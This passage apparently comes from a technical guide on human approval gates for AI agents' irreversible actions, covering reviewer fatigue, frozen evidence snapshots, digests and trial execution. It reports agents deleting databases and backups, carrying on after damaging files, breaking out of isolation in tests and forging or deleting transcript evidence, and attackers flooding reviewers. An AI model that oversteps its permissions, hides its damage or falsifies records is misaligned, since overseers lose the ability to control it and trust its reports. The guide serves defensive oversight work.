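*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) avoids the calculation for these cases. Its agents ask for approval when they are unsure or over budget, and before every irreversible action, however likely it is to be right. This wastes some reviews on irreversible actions that hardly matter, such as deleting an empty volume. A reasonable compromise is to require approval or ban the action when the worst plausible loss is more than the company could absorb, and to use the expected-loss rule otherwise.

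### How many actions would wait

The number of approval requests depends on how often agents do things that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude, the company's own model, to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API. About 0.8% appeared irreversible. The company's example is sending an email to a customer, so the figure includes actions that destroy nothing.

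Some of the sampled actions may have been simulations or tests, which the company could not distinguish from real use. Agents that make many small calls, such as coding agents, also count for more in the sample. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, and the share may well have changed as agents have moved into other kinds of work. The 0.8% figure can help estimate how many requests reviewers would face, but not how many of those actions were mistakes.

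At a rate of about 0.8%, 50 agents that each make 1,000 tool calls a day would take about 400 irreversible actions a day. One person could answer all 400 approval requests in an hour at nine seconds each, but at 12 minutes each they would take 80 hours, a full day's work for ten people.

### Reviewers who tire

The expected-loss rule treats each request separately, as if the reviewer were equally alert for all of them. If people pay less attention as requests pile up, every added request makes the reviewer less likely to catch a bad action in the others, and the rule should count that loss against asking.

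Suppose a reviewer handles 20 requests a day, each with an expected loss of $1,000 before review, and catches 80% of errors. The team considers adding a request to delete data worth $10,000, with a 0.5% chance that the deletion is a mistake. On its own, the request is worth reviewing, because review costs $25 and prevents an expected loss of $40 (0.5% × 80% × $10,000). But if the extra request lowers the catch rate by just 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss from the other 20 requests rises by $40 in total (0.2% × $20,000), which brings the cost of asking to $65, more than the $40 it saves.

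Turan simulated this effect with the 125 coding-agent actions. An AI model scored the harder ones for risk, and the gate sent everything above a chosen score to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed number of requests. Each request beyond that lowered the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Share of actions to send for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
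|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds of it, at all three capacities. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, and no human reviewers took part. The percentages are high because the test set consists mostly of hard cases that the risk scores separated badly. The simulation is good evidence that a gate can send reviewers too many requests if people tire in roughly this way, but a team can't use it to find its own limit.

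Unreviewed actions also affect one another. An agent that deletes the wrong index may build its next ten steps on the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that the expected harm of an unreviewed action, *h*, grows with the share of actions that run without review, *a*. The cost per action is (1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *h* × (1 + *βa*), where *c* is the cost of a review and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. If *h* is less than *c*, cost is lowest when the unreviewed share is (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), up to a maximum of 100%. In the book's example of a low-stakes agent, where *h* is a third of *c*, that share is 78%, so people review about a fifth of the actions. The exact share depends on *β*, which few teams could measure, but the model gives a reason to keep reviewing some low-stakes actions.

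### Capacity budgets

A capacity budget limits how many requests one reviewer receives in a shift. A team can set it by planting errors in requests throughout the day and finding how many requests reviewers can handle before they start to miss more of the errors. If a reviewer can do 20 careful reviews a day, and each agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, eight of them irreversible, one reviewer can cover two or three agents.

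Reviewer time should go first to the requests where review prevents the largest expected loss per minute. Some of it should be reserved for the strictest tier, or a busy morning of staging clean-ups could leave nobody to review a production deletion in the afternoon.

When the budget runs out, the remaining requests should wait or fail. Letting them run would make the gate weakest on the busiest days and give an attacker an easy way through. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who could handle 25, the malicious action was approved 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the gate sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people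 can intervene as one of the failures that can arise when many agents interact.

Reducing the number of approval requests is better than rationing them. If a provider allows a deletion to be undone for a period, the deletion can move to a tier that doesn't need approval. A reviewer can also approve the deletion of 30 temporary volumes in one request, provided that the request lists each volume.

Agents can often answer questions without asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies when an agent should stop searching for missing information and ask for it. Another search is worthwhile as long as it takes less time and effort than the chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the person's time and the wait for an answer. The same reasoning applies to preparing an approval request. The shop's agent could have looked up which environment `shop-data` belongs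 to in a second or two, and might then never have proposed the deletion. But searching can't replace the approval itself, because the agent has no authority to give it.

### When users write the rules

Another way to reduce interruptions is to have people decide in advance. Yan's study tested this with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. They supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond the tasks. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

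The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest oversteps, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for the group that approved each action and 53.9% for the group with the AI reviewer. Only the difference from the group that approved each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but writing them took time, and the total time saved was not statistically significant.

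Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in the rule-writing group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and users approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

So many came back to users because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which postpones the decision. The categories were broad. Booking the airport ride that the task called for and buying an unrequested lounge pass both counted as spending money, so "allow" would permit too much and "never" would block necessary actions. Before writing their rules, participants had judged two examples from each category. In 66 cases they wanted the two treated differently, and 53 of the resulting rules were "ask". Breadth wasn't the whole explanation, because 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where every action in the script was an overstep.

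It is less clear why they then approved so much. When prompted about an overstep, the rule-writing group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. For permanently deleting an old work timesheet, the rates were 59% and 35%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it and so weren't counted in the rule-writing group's rate. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. Every user in the rule-writing group who was asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many people would welcome such a call even if they hadn't requested it. The participants also had nothing real at stake and were not engineers responsible for a database.

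An "ask" rule is only as good as the person who answers. A narrow rule can settle some requests in advance, without asking anyone. For example, "Never delete a volume that a production server has used in the past year" would have blocked the request to delete `shop-data` if a nightly job uses it.

### Testing a threshold on past logs

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of moving a threshold before a team makes the change, using the logs of an agent already in use. In the experiments, a second AI model scored the risk of each tool call, and the original system ran every call regardless of its score. The researchers then replayed the logs to see where a proposed gate would first have acted differently.

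If the new gate would have allowed every call in a logged run, the log already contains the outcome. If the gate would have stopped the run, the team has to state what it assumes would have followed, for example that the agent fails its task and does no further harm. If the gate would have refused a call and let the agent continue, the log can't show what the agent would have done next.

The method worked well for gates that stop the run. Replaying 1,000 runs in a test environment predicted policy violations in 3.9% of runs, and live tests of the gate found 3.0%. However, the log must record when the harm occurred. If four calls have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, a gate that stops anything above 0.94 would end the run at the third call, preventing harm at the fourth but not at the second. In one set of 300 runs, the researchers could guarantee a violation rate of at most 6.4%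 with this timing information and at most 15.9% without it.

Retries change the answer because a refused agent's loop keeps producing new attempts. The agent may give up, find a safe method or do the same damage another way. Zhao and colleagues examined two gates that allowed retries, using 7,200 logged runs, 34.5% of which had violations without any gate. The first gate would have intervened in 14% of the runs and the second in 41%.

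| | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
| Range of violation rates compatible with the log | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate if every refusal ends the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Estimate after rerunning the refused cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Result in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |

To narrow the ranges, the researchers went back to each point where a gate would have refused a call, delivered the refusal and let the agent continue. They could do this because they had saved the state of the test environment before risky calls. The reruns took 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live on the full set. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a gate only if it kept violations to at most 25% and completed at least 37% of the tasks, with a margin for statistical error. The reruns and the live tests both led them to accept the second gate and reject the first. They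 would have reversed both decisions if they had taken the estimates at face value and treated every refusal as the end of the run.

The refusals came from an automatic gate in a test environment, but the problem is the same when a person refuses. If the shop's reviewer rejects the deletion of `shop-data`, the agent may propose emptying the volume instead. Repeated requests also make it more likely that an error is approved. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors and an agent submits the same wrong action three times, the chance of at least one approval is 49%, assuming independent decisions. The gate should therefore show earlier refusals with any new request for the same target and limit the number of attempts.

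Stopping a run doesn't remove all the risk either, since somebody may finish the job by hand. In the 1,000-run test, the gate stopped 372 runs before any harm occurred. If more than about 16% of those had led to harm later, the total harm rate would have passed 10%.

A team can use a permissive gate's log to evaluate a stricter gate, but a strict gate's log doesn't show what the refused actions would have done. Companies that cautiously start by requiring approval for everything will therefore need further evidence before they relax that requirement.

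### Evidence for moving the threshold

Raising the approval threshold means that fewer actions wait for a person. Many users decide this intuitively. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring and argues against requiring approval for every action. That argument is reasonable for code edits, which users can inspect and undo, but weak for a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

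Elastic, which sells software for monitoring and automating IT systems, proposes a slower route in its guide *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*. The automation first gathers evidence, then recommends actions, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone on one proven type of incident. Elastic warns against removing the approval gate after a handful of successful runs and lists six measures to review first. All six are relevant to the expected-loss rule, but each can be misleading.

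| Measure | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal acceptance rate | How often proposals are right | Tired reviewers accept more too |
| Reviewer edits or declines | What is still going wrong | Some declines are false rejections |
| Approval age (the time until a decision) | The cost of delay | A fast answer may be a careless one |
| Action success rate | Whether the action runs reliably | Deleting the wrong volume also succeeds |
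| Verification success rate | Whether the action solved the problem | The damage may appear elsewhere, or months later |
| Rollback rate | How often a bad action got through | An irreversible action has no rollback |

The guide gives no target values, and its worked example is clearing a cache on one machine, which is much easier to recover from than a deletion. For destructive actions, the acceptance rate needs a second check, since 99% acceptance could mean excellent proposals or inattentive reviewers. Planting errors in some proposals can show which it is. A second person can also re-examine a random sample of past decisions, including rejections, since nobody saw what the rejected actions would have done.

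A good case for raising the threshold covers one narrow class of action, such as deleting temporary volumes that a particular build job created in staging. About 600 consecutive correct proposals would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% are wrong, if conditions stay the same. Elastic adds that the choice of target, the permissions, the verification and the rollback must all be narrow and repeatable. Even then, only the wait for a person's approval should be removed. The automation should still collect evidence, check the result and keep a record, and people should still audit a sample.

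The threshold should come down again when those conditions change. The clearest reason to lower it is a new model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model behind their agent, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log was no longer good evidence of how the agent would behave. Other good reasons are a backup that fails its restore test, a bad action that nobody caught, or a move to different agent software. If reviewers start missing planted errors, though, lowering the threshold will probably make things worse, because it sends them more requests. The team should instead cut the reviewers' load, add reviewers or forbid the most dangerous actions.

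For the online shop, 600 clean deletions of temporary staging volumes would justify letting the agent delete that one class of volume without approval. They would not be evidence about `shop-data`, which is in production.

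## What a frozen evidence snapshot contains

The people deciding on the `shop-data` volume need to know exactly what the action would delete, what still uses the volume and whether the data could be recovered. In its request, the agent says only that it believes the volume is left over from an old test. So before contacting anyone, the gate looks up the facts itself and saves them, with their sources, in a frozen snapshot.

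Elastic says a useful gate ties five things, which it calls bindings, together in one record: the evidence behind the proposal, the exact action, the person who decided, the deadline for deciding, and the outcome. The snapshot holds the evidence, the action and the deadline. The gate adds the person and the outcome to the receipt later, because nobody has decided and nothing has run when the snapshot is taken. Elastic warns that people given an "Approve" button without evidence are only being asked to accept the automation's confidence.

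### The snapshot for `shop-data`

This is the full snapshot for the constructed example. All times are in UTC on 18 November 2026.

| Field | Recorded value | Source and time |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and parameters | Delete one volume, and delete its backups too (the provider's default) | Agent's tool call, 14:02:03; defaults from the provider's API definition |
| Target | `shop-data`, identifier `vol-48213`, 200 gigabytes | Provider's volume record, 14:02:04 |
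| Environment and owner | Production; orders team | Provider's volume record and the company's service list, 14:02:04 |
| User's instruction | "Staging won't take new releases. Please find out why and fix it." | Engineer's message, 13:41:17 |
| Agent's reason (not verified) | "Leftover volume from an old test, not in use." | Agent, 14:02:03 |
| Current state | No server has it attached now. **A production server last wrote to it at 02:14 today**, and wrote to it on each of the past 30 nights | Provider's attachment history and usage metrics, 14:02:05 |
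| Expected effects | Removes all data on the volume at once; frees 200 gigabytes of the account's storage limit | Provider's API documentation and volume record, 14:02:05 |
| Dependants | Nightly production job `archive-orders`, next run at 02:00 tomorrow | Production job schedule, 14:02:06 |
| Backup and rollback | The provider holds no backup; a deletion through the API has no undo | Provider's backup list and API documentation, 14:02:06 |
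| Rule that triggered review | Deleting a production volume needs two approvers | Gate's policy, version 31 |
| Earlier requests for this target | None | Gate's log, 14:02:06 |
| If declined | The volume stays; staging remains blocked until someone frees space another way | Provider's storage limit record, 14:02:06 |
| Known gaps | Nobody has examined the files; the gate cannot search for backups outside the provider | Gate, 14:02:07 |
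| Expiry | 14:17:07 | Gate's policy, version 31 |

The agent checked only the staging servers and concluded that nothing was using the volume, but a production server had written to it less than 12 hours earlier.

A reviewer could overlook one line among fourteen, so the gate should put this conflict at the top of the page. AWS advises highlighting the key decision factors. Elastic recommends answering five questions in order: what the reviewer is deciding, what evidence supports it, which target and parameters the action will use, what effect it should have and how far it could spread, and what happens if the reviewer declines or does nothing. Elastic's sample request, for clearing a cache, omits the last answer. That answer is worth including because a reviewer who thinks declining will prolong an outage may approve too readily.

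### The errors each field can expose

The snapshot should state the exact operation and its parameters, so that the reviewer approves one specific action. Approving "free up space for staging" would let the agent choose how to do it. In UT Austin's example, an agent's request to publish a make-up quiz lists the course, the quiz, the one student who may take it, the opening and closing times, and a digest of the questions. The snapshot should also include settings the agent left at their defaults. The shop's agent never mentioned backups, but the provider deletes them along with the volume unless the request specifies otherwise.

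The raw text of a command is a poor substitute for these fields, because the same deletion can take many forms. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) translates shell commands, API requests and browser clicks into one kind of record, with fields such as the operation, the target, the systems touched and whether the action is reversible. In a benchmark of 96 scenarios, each rewritten in several forms, the translated records stayed the same when only the wording changed, while rules that matched the text failed. An outside test would be more convincing, because Wang designed both the method and the benchmark, and a commercial product uses the method.

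The target's identifier lets a reviewer catch a mix-up between two volumes with the same name. The environment shows whether a staging job has reached production. The owner is the person or team most likely to know what the data are for, so a reviewer who is unsure can ask them before deciding.

The user's instruction shows whether anyone asked for this action, and in this case nobody did. The gate should copy the original message because the agent's paraphrase may already contain a misunderstanding. The copy also remains available if the agent loses the original. If a gate had controlled OpenClaw's deletions from Summer Yue's mailbox, her instruction to wait would have appeared beside each proposed deletion, even after compaction removed it from the agent's context.

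Sources disagree about whether to include the agent's reasons. AWS wants reviewers to have the agent's chain of reasoning, while *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer that discards the agent's justification before identifying the action. The two approaches are compatible. The reasons help a reviewer find the mistake, and here they show that the agent never considered production, but they should not influence how the gate identifies the action. The snapshot can therefore show them under a label such as "not verified", and the gate can ignore them.

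The current state corrects beliefs that are wrong or out of date. It should cover more than the present moment, because no server had `shop-data` attached at 14:02, and checking only that would have supported the agent. The list of dependants exposes damage that would appear elsewhere, such as `archive-orders` failing at 02:00, long after the agent had reported success.

Expected effects include changes the request doesn't mention. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The update succeeds, but a trigger (a database rule that runs automatically after a change) also adds a notification that nobody approved. A reviewer can object to the notification only if it appears in the snapshot, and capturing it there usually requires a dry run or a trial execution.

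The snapshot's backup entry should state where the backup is, how old it is, when someone last restored it and whether it would survive the proposed action. Recording only that a backup exists would be dangerous. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data, so one deletion removed both.

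The snapshot's description of the undo option needs the same care. Railway's undo once covered only deletions made in the dashboard, so a reviewer who had read "recoverable for 48 hours" would have approved an API deletion on a false basis. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway employee explained this limit in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer who had asked for a lost volume back. Railway has since changed the rule, so statements about a provider's rules need a date, as statements about a volume do.

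The snapshot includes the rule that triggered the review, so the reviewer can see why the action needs approval. This can also reveal a fault in the gate. If the rule were "deletion in staging" but the environment field were "production", the gate would have misclassified the action and might have required one approver instead of two.

Listing known gaps in the snapshot keeps a reviewer from mistaking missing evidence for a sign that the action is safe. "No backup found" could mean that no backup exists or that the gate searched in only one place. Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch system deals with the same problem when it checks an action's effects. It calls a result *exact* if the observed changes match the approved ones, *diverged* if they don't, and *indeterminate* if it can't establish that it observed every relevant change. A gate can similarly write "not checked" or "unavailable" instead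 of leaving a field empty. If a required fact is missing, the gate should fail closed.

The expiry time helps keep reviewers from deciding on old evidence. A reviewer who opens this request at 16:00 should see that it has expired, because another server may have started using the volume in the meantime.

### Why the facts should come from system records

UT Austin's lecture says that "the agent's own report is not evidence". If the agent misread the situation when it wrote the request, it will probably repeat the error in its summary. It may also leave out details that would make a refusal more likely. Zhang and colleagues call it self-attestation when an agent both defines the approved result and reports whether it happened. In their design, the user or application defines the approved result, and a separate interface to the database observes the changes.

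*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) applies a similar rule to deciding whether an agent has finished its work. Its system, SpecHarness, accepts evidence only from trusted observers and checks its provider, channel, coverage and the version it describes. An agent's claim alone can't mark anything as done. The same checks make sense before an action runs. For `shop-data`, the gate would query the provider with its own read-only credential and record each answer with its source and time.

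Text stored in a trusted system can still be unreliable. Many providers let customers attach a description to a volume, and an agent with permission to edit it could write "safe to delete". A person may also have entered the wrong environment label. Facts that the provider's software records automatically, such as the time of the last write, are harder to falsify or enter incorrectly. If a description or label conflicts with these facts, the snapshot should show both, as when a volume labelled "test" receives production writes every night.

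Some useful evidence exists only in the agent's session, such as the error message that made it suspect the storage limit. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to use this evidence without relying on the agent's summary. It defines a piece of evidence as an action the agent took, paired with the direct response it received. The agent gives the position numbers of these pairs in the session's history, and a program copies out the originals.

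Suppose the shop agent checked the account's storage use in its seventh tool call, and the provider answered that all 1,000 gigabytes were taken. The agent would cite call 7, and the reviewer would see the actual query and answer. As long as the agent can't edit the history, it couldn't change "1,000" to "900" or invent a check it never made.

Cai and colleagues ask the agent to include every pivotal step and nothing else. If proof is missing, the agent should take further actions to create it. For example, an agent that has installed a browser extension might look for the extension's icon in the toolbar. Before an approval, these extra steps would have to be read-only.

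The experiments trained small models to complete tasks on simulated Android phones and then prove to an AI judge that they had succeeded. One 8-billion-parameter model completed 10.1% of 138 test tasks before training and 36.2% afterwards. Conventional training on the same practice tasks brought it to 19.6%. The agents ended up submitting about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task. The experiments used a single benchmark, and no person decided whether to approve an action. The success rates measure how well the agents completed the tasks, not how well anyone judged the evidence.

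Letting the agent choose the evidence can also mislead the reviewer even when the records are authentic. For example, the shop's agent could cite its search for staging servers that used `shop-data`, along with the genuine result, "none". The training also rewarded agents for convincing the judge, which is risky when an agent needs permission to delete something. The gate should always collect its fixed list of facts, and the agent's citations should only add to them.

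### Freezing the evidence

The systems keep changing during the few seconds it takes to collect the facts. In the example, the gate read the volume's record at 14:02:04 and the job schedule at 14:02:06. A job added in between would appear in the schedule but not in the volume's record, so the snapshot includes the time at which the gate read each fact. `shop-data` can also change after the snapshot is frozen, so the gate will have to recheck it before any deletion.

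Next, the gate puts the record into a canonical form, meaning that the same content always produces exactly the same text. It needs this because a hash function works on characters and not on meaning. Suppose the agent sends this request in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

`{"target": "vol-48213", "operation": "volume.delete"}`

Another program might list the operation first or leave out the spaces. The deletion would be the same but the digest would be different. *Faramesh* removes such differences by filling in defaults, replacing free wording with a fixed vocabulary and putting the fields in a fixed order. With the environment added from the provider's records, the result could be:

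`{"delete_backups":true,"environment":"production","operation":"volume.delete","target":"vol-48213"}`

*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out detailed rules for the formatting part of this job. Its scheme sorts field names, removes spaces between elements and writes every number in one way, so `4.50` becomes `4.5`. The specification has several open-source implementations but is not an official internet standard.

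The scheme keeps the order of lists, so if the order of 30 volumes to be deleted has no meaning, the gate should sort them itself. The scheme also stores numbers with limited precision. The identifiers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both be stored as the first number, so two different volumes would share one digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such long numbers as text to avoid this.

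The gate then runs the canonical text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters. Separate digests for the action and the whole snapshot are useful. The gate can use the action's digest to check that the action about to run is the one the reviewer approved. The snapshot's digest ties that approval to the evidence. If the gate gathers fresh evidence an hour later, the snapshot's digest will change even though the action has not.

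AWS advises writing the full decision context to durable storage before notifying the reviewer, partly because the context is often too large for a notification. This order also means that if the write fails, no request goes out, so nobody can approve an action whose evidence is missing. Reviewers should open the record through the same login they use to approve. When they can't, for instance when they approve by email, AWS suggests a link that expires quickly. Until it expires, the link lets anyone who obtains it read the record, so this method is less suitable for sensitive material.

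The agent must not be able to write to this storage. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, bases this requirement on an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of isolation during internal security tests and reached other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brömme reports that the evaluation group METR and the safety lab Redwood Research investigated the incident and documented attempts by agents to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts, as well as a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. An agent's session history is therefore only trustworthy if other software records it outside the agent's reach. The gate's own credential should let the gate add records but not change or delete old ones.

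Finally, the gate shows the reviewer the stored version. EffectMatch does this by displaying the normalised content and tying the approval to that same content. A system can easily break this rule by accident. For example, an agent might post "OK to remove an unused test volume?" in a chat channel, while the button underneath approves the digest of a production deletion. Every technical check would pass, even though the reviewer had agreed to something else. The approval page should build its text from the stored record, show identifiers in full and recompute the digest when it loads. A link to a live dashboard can help the reviewer investigate further, but the dashboard's numbers may change, so the snapshot should also include any figure that matters to the decision.

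### What a matching digest proves

If someone later changes one character of the stored snapshot, its digest will no longer match the one the gate computed. A match is therefore strong evidence that the snapshot is the one the gate froze. Brömme adds that if an independent service has recorded the digest with a date, a match also shows that the snapshot existed by that date.

This protection fails if the digest is stored where an intruder can replace both it and the record. Brömme proposes publishing digests on a blockchain, but also accepts trusted timestamping services or append-only logs. No experiments support the proposal. A log in a separate account is probably enough for a company that mainly wants to stop its agents from rewriting evidence. An outside service is more valuable when a customer or regulator might suspect the company itself, because whoever runs an internal log could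 still alter it.

A matching digest shows that a record hasn't changed since it was frozen, but not that the record is true or complete. If the provider's metrics service had failed and returned "no writes recorded", the gate would have frozen that error and the digest would still match. It would also match if the snapshot had omitted `archive-orders`, or if an intruder who controlled the software that collects the facts had frozen a harmless substitute from the start. Signing each fact with its source's key helps to show where the fact came from, but a source can sign a mistake. Reviewers should know that a green "verified" mark refers only to the record's integrity, and the label "unchanged since 14:02:07" would make this clearer.

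### A short selection or the agent's full context

A gate could preserve everything the agent had seen, so that no one has to choose which facts to include. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes something close to this for a network in which agents with different owners work together under rules stored on a blockchain. When a monitor detects unusual behaviour, it freezes the agent and captures its whole context window, its tool calls, its messages to other agents, its unfinished output and the state of the contracts that govern its task. The system seals all this with a digest. A person then decides whether to dismiss the alarm as false, let the agent continue with clearer instructions, hand the task to another agent, or end the whole job.

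That capture suits an investigation into why an agent went wrong, but it happens after an anomaly rather than before a proposed deletion. Ruan and Zhang had not yet run their main experiments, so there is no evidence on whether people make better decisions with it.

An agent's full context is too long to read before an approval, and it can still lack evidence the approver needs. A session of 200,000 tokens, the units in which models process text, is roughly 150,000 words and would take about ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. The context also contains only what the agent looked at. The shop agent's context would include the search for staging servers and the guess about an old test, but not the nightly writes from production, because the agent never checked for them. That fact, the most important in the snapshot, had to come from outside the session.

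A short selection, by contrast, may leave out a fact that an unusual case depends on, because somebody decided in advance which facts to collect. AWS's advice suggests a sensible combination of storing the full context and showing the reviewer the key factors. The snapshot can cite the session by its digest, so that a reviewer with doubts can open the exact version that the gate saved. At around 800 kilobytes of text per session, the 400 requests a day from the earlier example of 50 agents would take up about 320 megabytes, so storage is a much smaller constraint than the reviewer's time.

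### Secrets and personal data

Capturing more evidence can also expose sensitive information. Capturing the PocketOS agent's full context could have copied the Railway token the agent found into the approval system, where every reviewer might have been able to use it. The gate should remove passwords, tokens and keys before it computes the digest, and leave a marker such as "API token removed". If it removes them afterwards, the version on the reviewer's screen will no longer match the digest. Brömme says redaction, character encoding, timestamps and attachments all need fixed rules before hashing.

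How much personal data a snapshot should include depends on the action. For a bulk deletion, "41,200 customer records, the newest from yesterday" is usually more useful to a reviewer than the customers' names, and it doesn't expose anyone. For the deletion of a single customer's account, the reviewer needs enough detail to confirm it is the right customer, but rarely needs the order history. Brömme recommends keeping prompts, transcripts and personal data in controlled storage and sending only digests to any outside service.

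Even a digest can leak a secret if the original is easy to guess. For example, a computer can quickly hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the record before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays private.

Redaction can also hide a fact that would have changed the reviewer's decision. If the gate hides a volume's file names because they contain customers' names, the reviewer won't see that one file is called `orders-2025-only-copy`. The gate should list the omission under known gaps and identify someone who has permission to see the file names.

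## Finding out what an action would do before it is committed

The snapshot for `shop-data` can list the deletion's expected effects because the request names one volume and the provider documents what deleting a volume does. A reviewer can often learn much less from a shell command, because its effects can depend on files that don't appear in it. To find out its effects, the gate can use the tool's dry-run mode, have a model predict the result, hold file changes in a staging area, or run the command in an isolated copy and record what happens.

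### Why command text can mislead

In the `make clean && make` example from Wu and colleagues, the command runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "clean". In one workspace that deletes only build files, but in the other it deletes the source code in `src/` and its history in `.git/`.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging files, covering 13 agent products from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter that judged commands by their text contributed to the problem. For example, a filter might block `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but let the agent delete the same file through Python. In 31 reports, an approval prompt gave the user too little information. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

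Of the 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletions and 44% involved overwriting or other unwanted writes. The damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable in 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so waiting for an agent to report its own damage is a poor safeguard.

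People rarely publish reports about agents that behaved well, so the study can't show how often agents cause harm. Better evidence would not have prevented all of these cases. In 80 reports, commands ran under automatic approval, often because the user was tired of answering prompts.

### Dry runs and saved plans

A dry run is a tool's own preview of what it would do. In the dangerous workspace, `make -n clean` would print the commands that delete `src/` and `.git/` without running them. But if the Makefile called a script to delete them, the preview would show only the script's name. A Makefile can also mark commands to run even during a dry run, so the preview isn't entirely safe in a project that nobody has checked.

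HashiCorp's Terraform has a more thorough preview. Engineers write configuration files describing the servers, networks and databases they want, and Terraform changes the real ones to match. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan by reading the current state of the existing objects, comparing its records with the configuration, and listing the actions that would make the objects match it, without carrying them out.

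An approval gate for Terraform needs a saved plan. If nobody saves the plan, Terraform works out a new one when the engineer applies the configuration, and could make different changes from the ones the reviewer approved. With a saved plan, Terraform makes only the changes in the file.

HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows that, for each object, such a file records the planned actions, the settings before and after, and any values that will be known only once the change runs, such as the identifier of a new server. The file also includes a copy of Terraform's record of the infrastructure from before the change.

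In the tutorial, an engineer changes a single value called `secret_key`. Terraform can't update the object in place, so the plan lists a deletion followed by a creation. Replacing this object does no harm because it is only a randomly generated name, but replacing a database in the same way could destroy its data. A reviewer would be much more likely to notice that risk from "1 to destroy" in the plan than from the edit itself, which looks ordinary.

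The gate has to control who can apply the plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing it a saved plan file as approval, so it runs the plan without asking for confirmation, even if the plan deletes resources. An agent that can both save and apply a plan can therefore act without human approval. The gate should also restrict access to the plan file, which stores secrets in readable form even when Terraform hides them on screen.

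A saved plan can also go out of date. Terraform rejects a plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was saved, according to a reply in kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. However, that record doesn't change when a server writes new orders to a volume. The plan describes the volume and its settings, so it can show that Terraform will destroy the volume, but not that someone still needs the files on it.

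### Holding changes in a staging file system

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the disk. The agent's commands run normally, but their changes go to a separate store. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS applies the edit to a copy. The agent can't commit its own changes. The user later reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them.

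YoloFS saves the state after every command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. Restoring files can't undo reading a password, so YoloFS can ask the user before letting a command open a sensitive file.

This allows an agent to work with fewer interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it succeeded about equally often. However, the final review can involve far too many files for a person to check one by one. In one performance test, a session of work on the Linux kernel left more than 100,000 files to commit.

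To test whether agents would notice hidden damage, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command also destroyed or overwrote files. After seeing the changes, the agent reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted it in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent treated this as a normal part of deployment. The researchers count all three as correctable because the changes were still waiting for review. But a program played the user, so the tests don't show that a person would have caught the damage.

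### Trial execution with Caper

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each shell command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It works in five steps:

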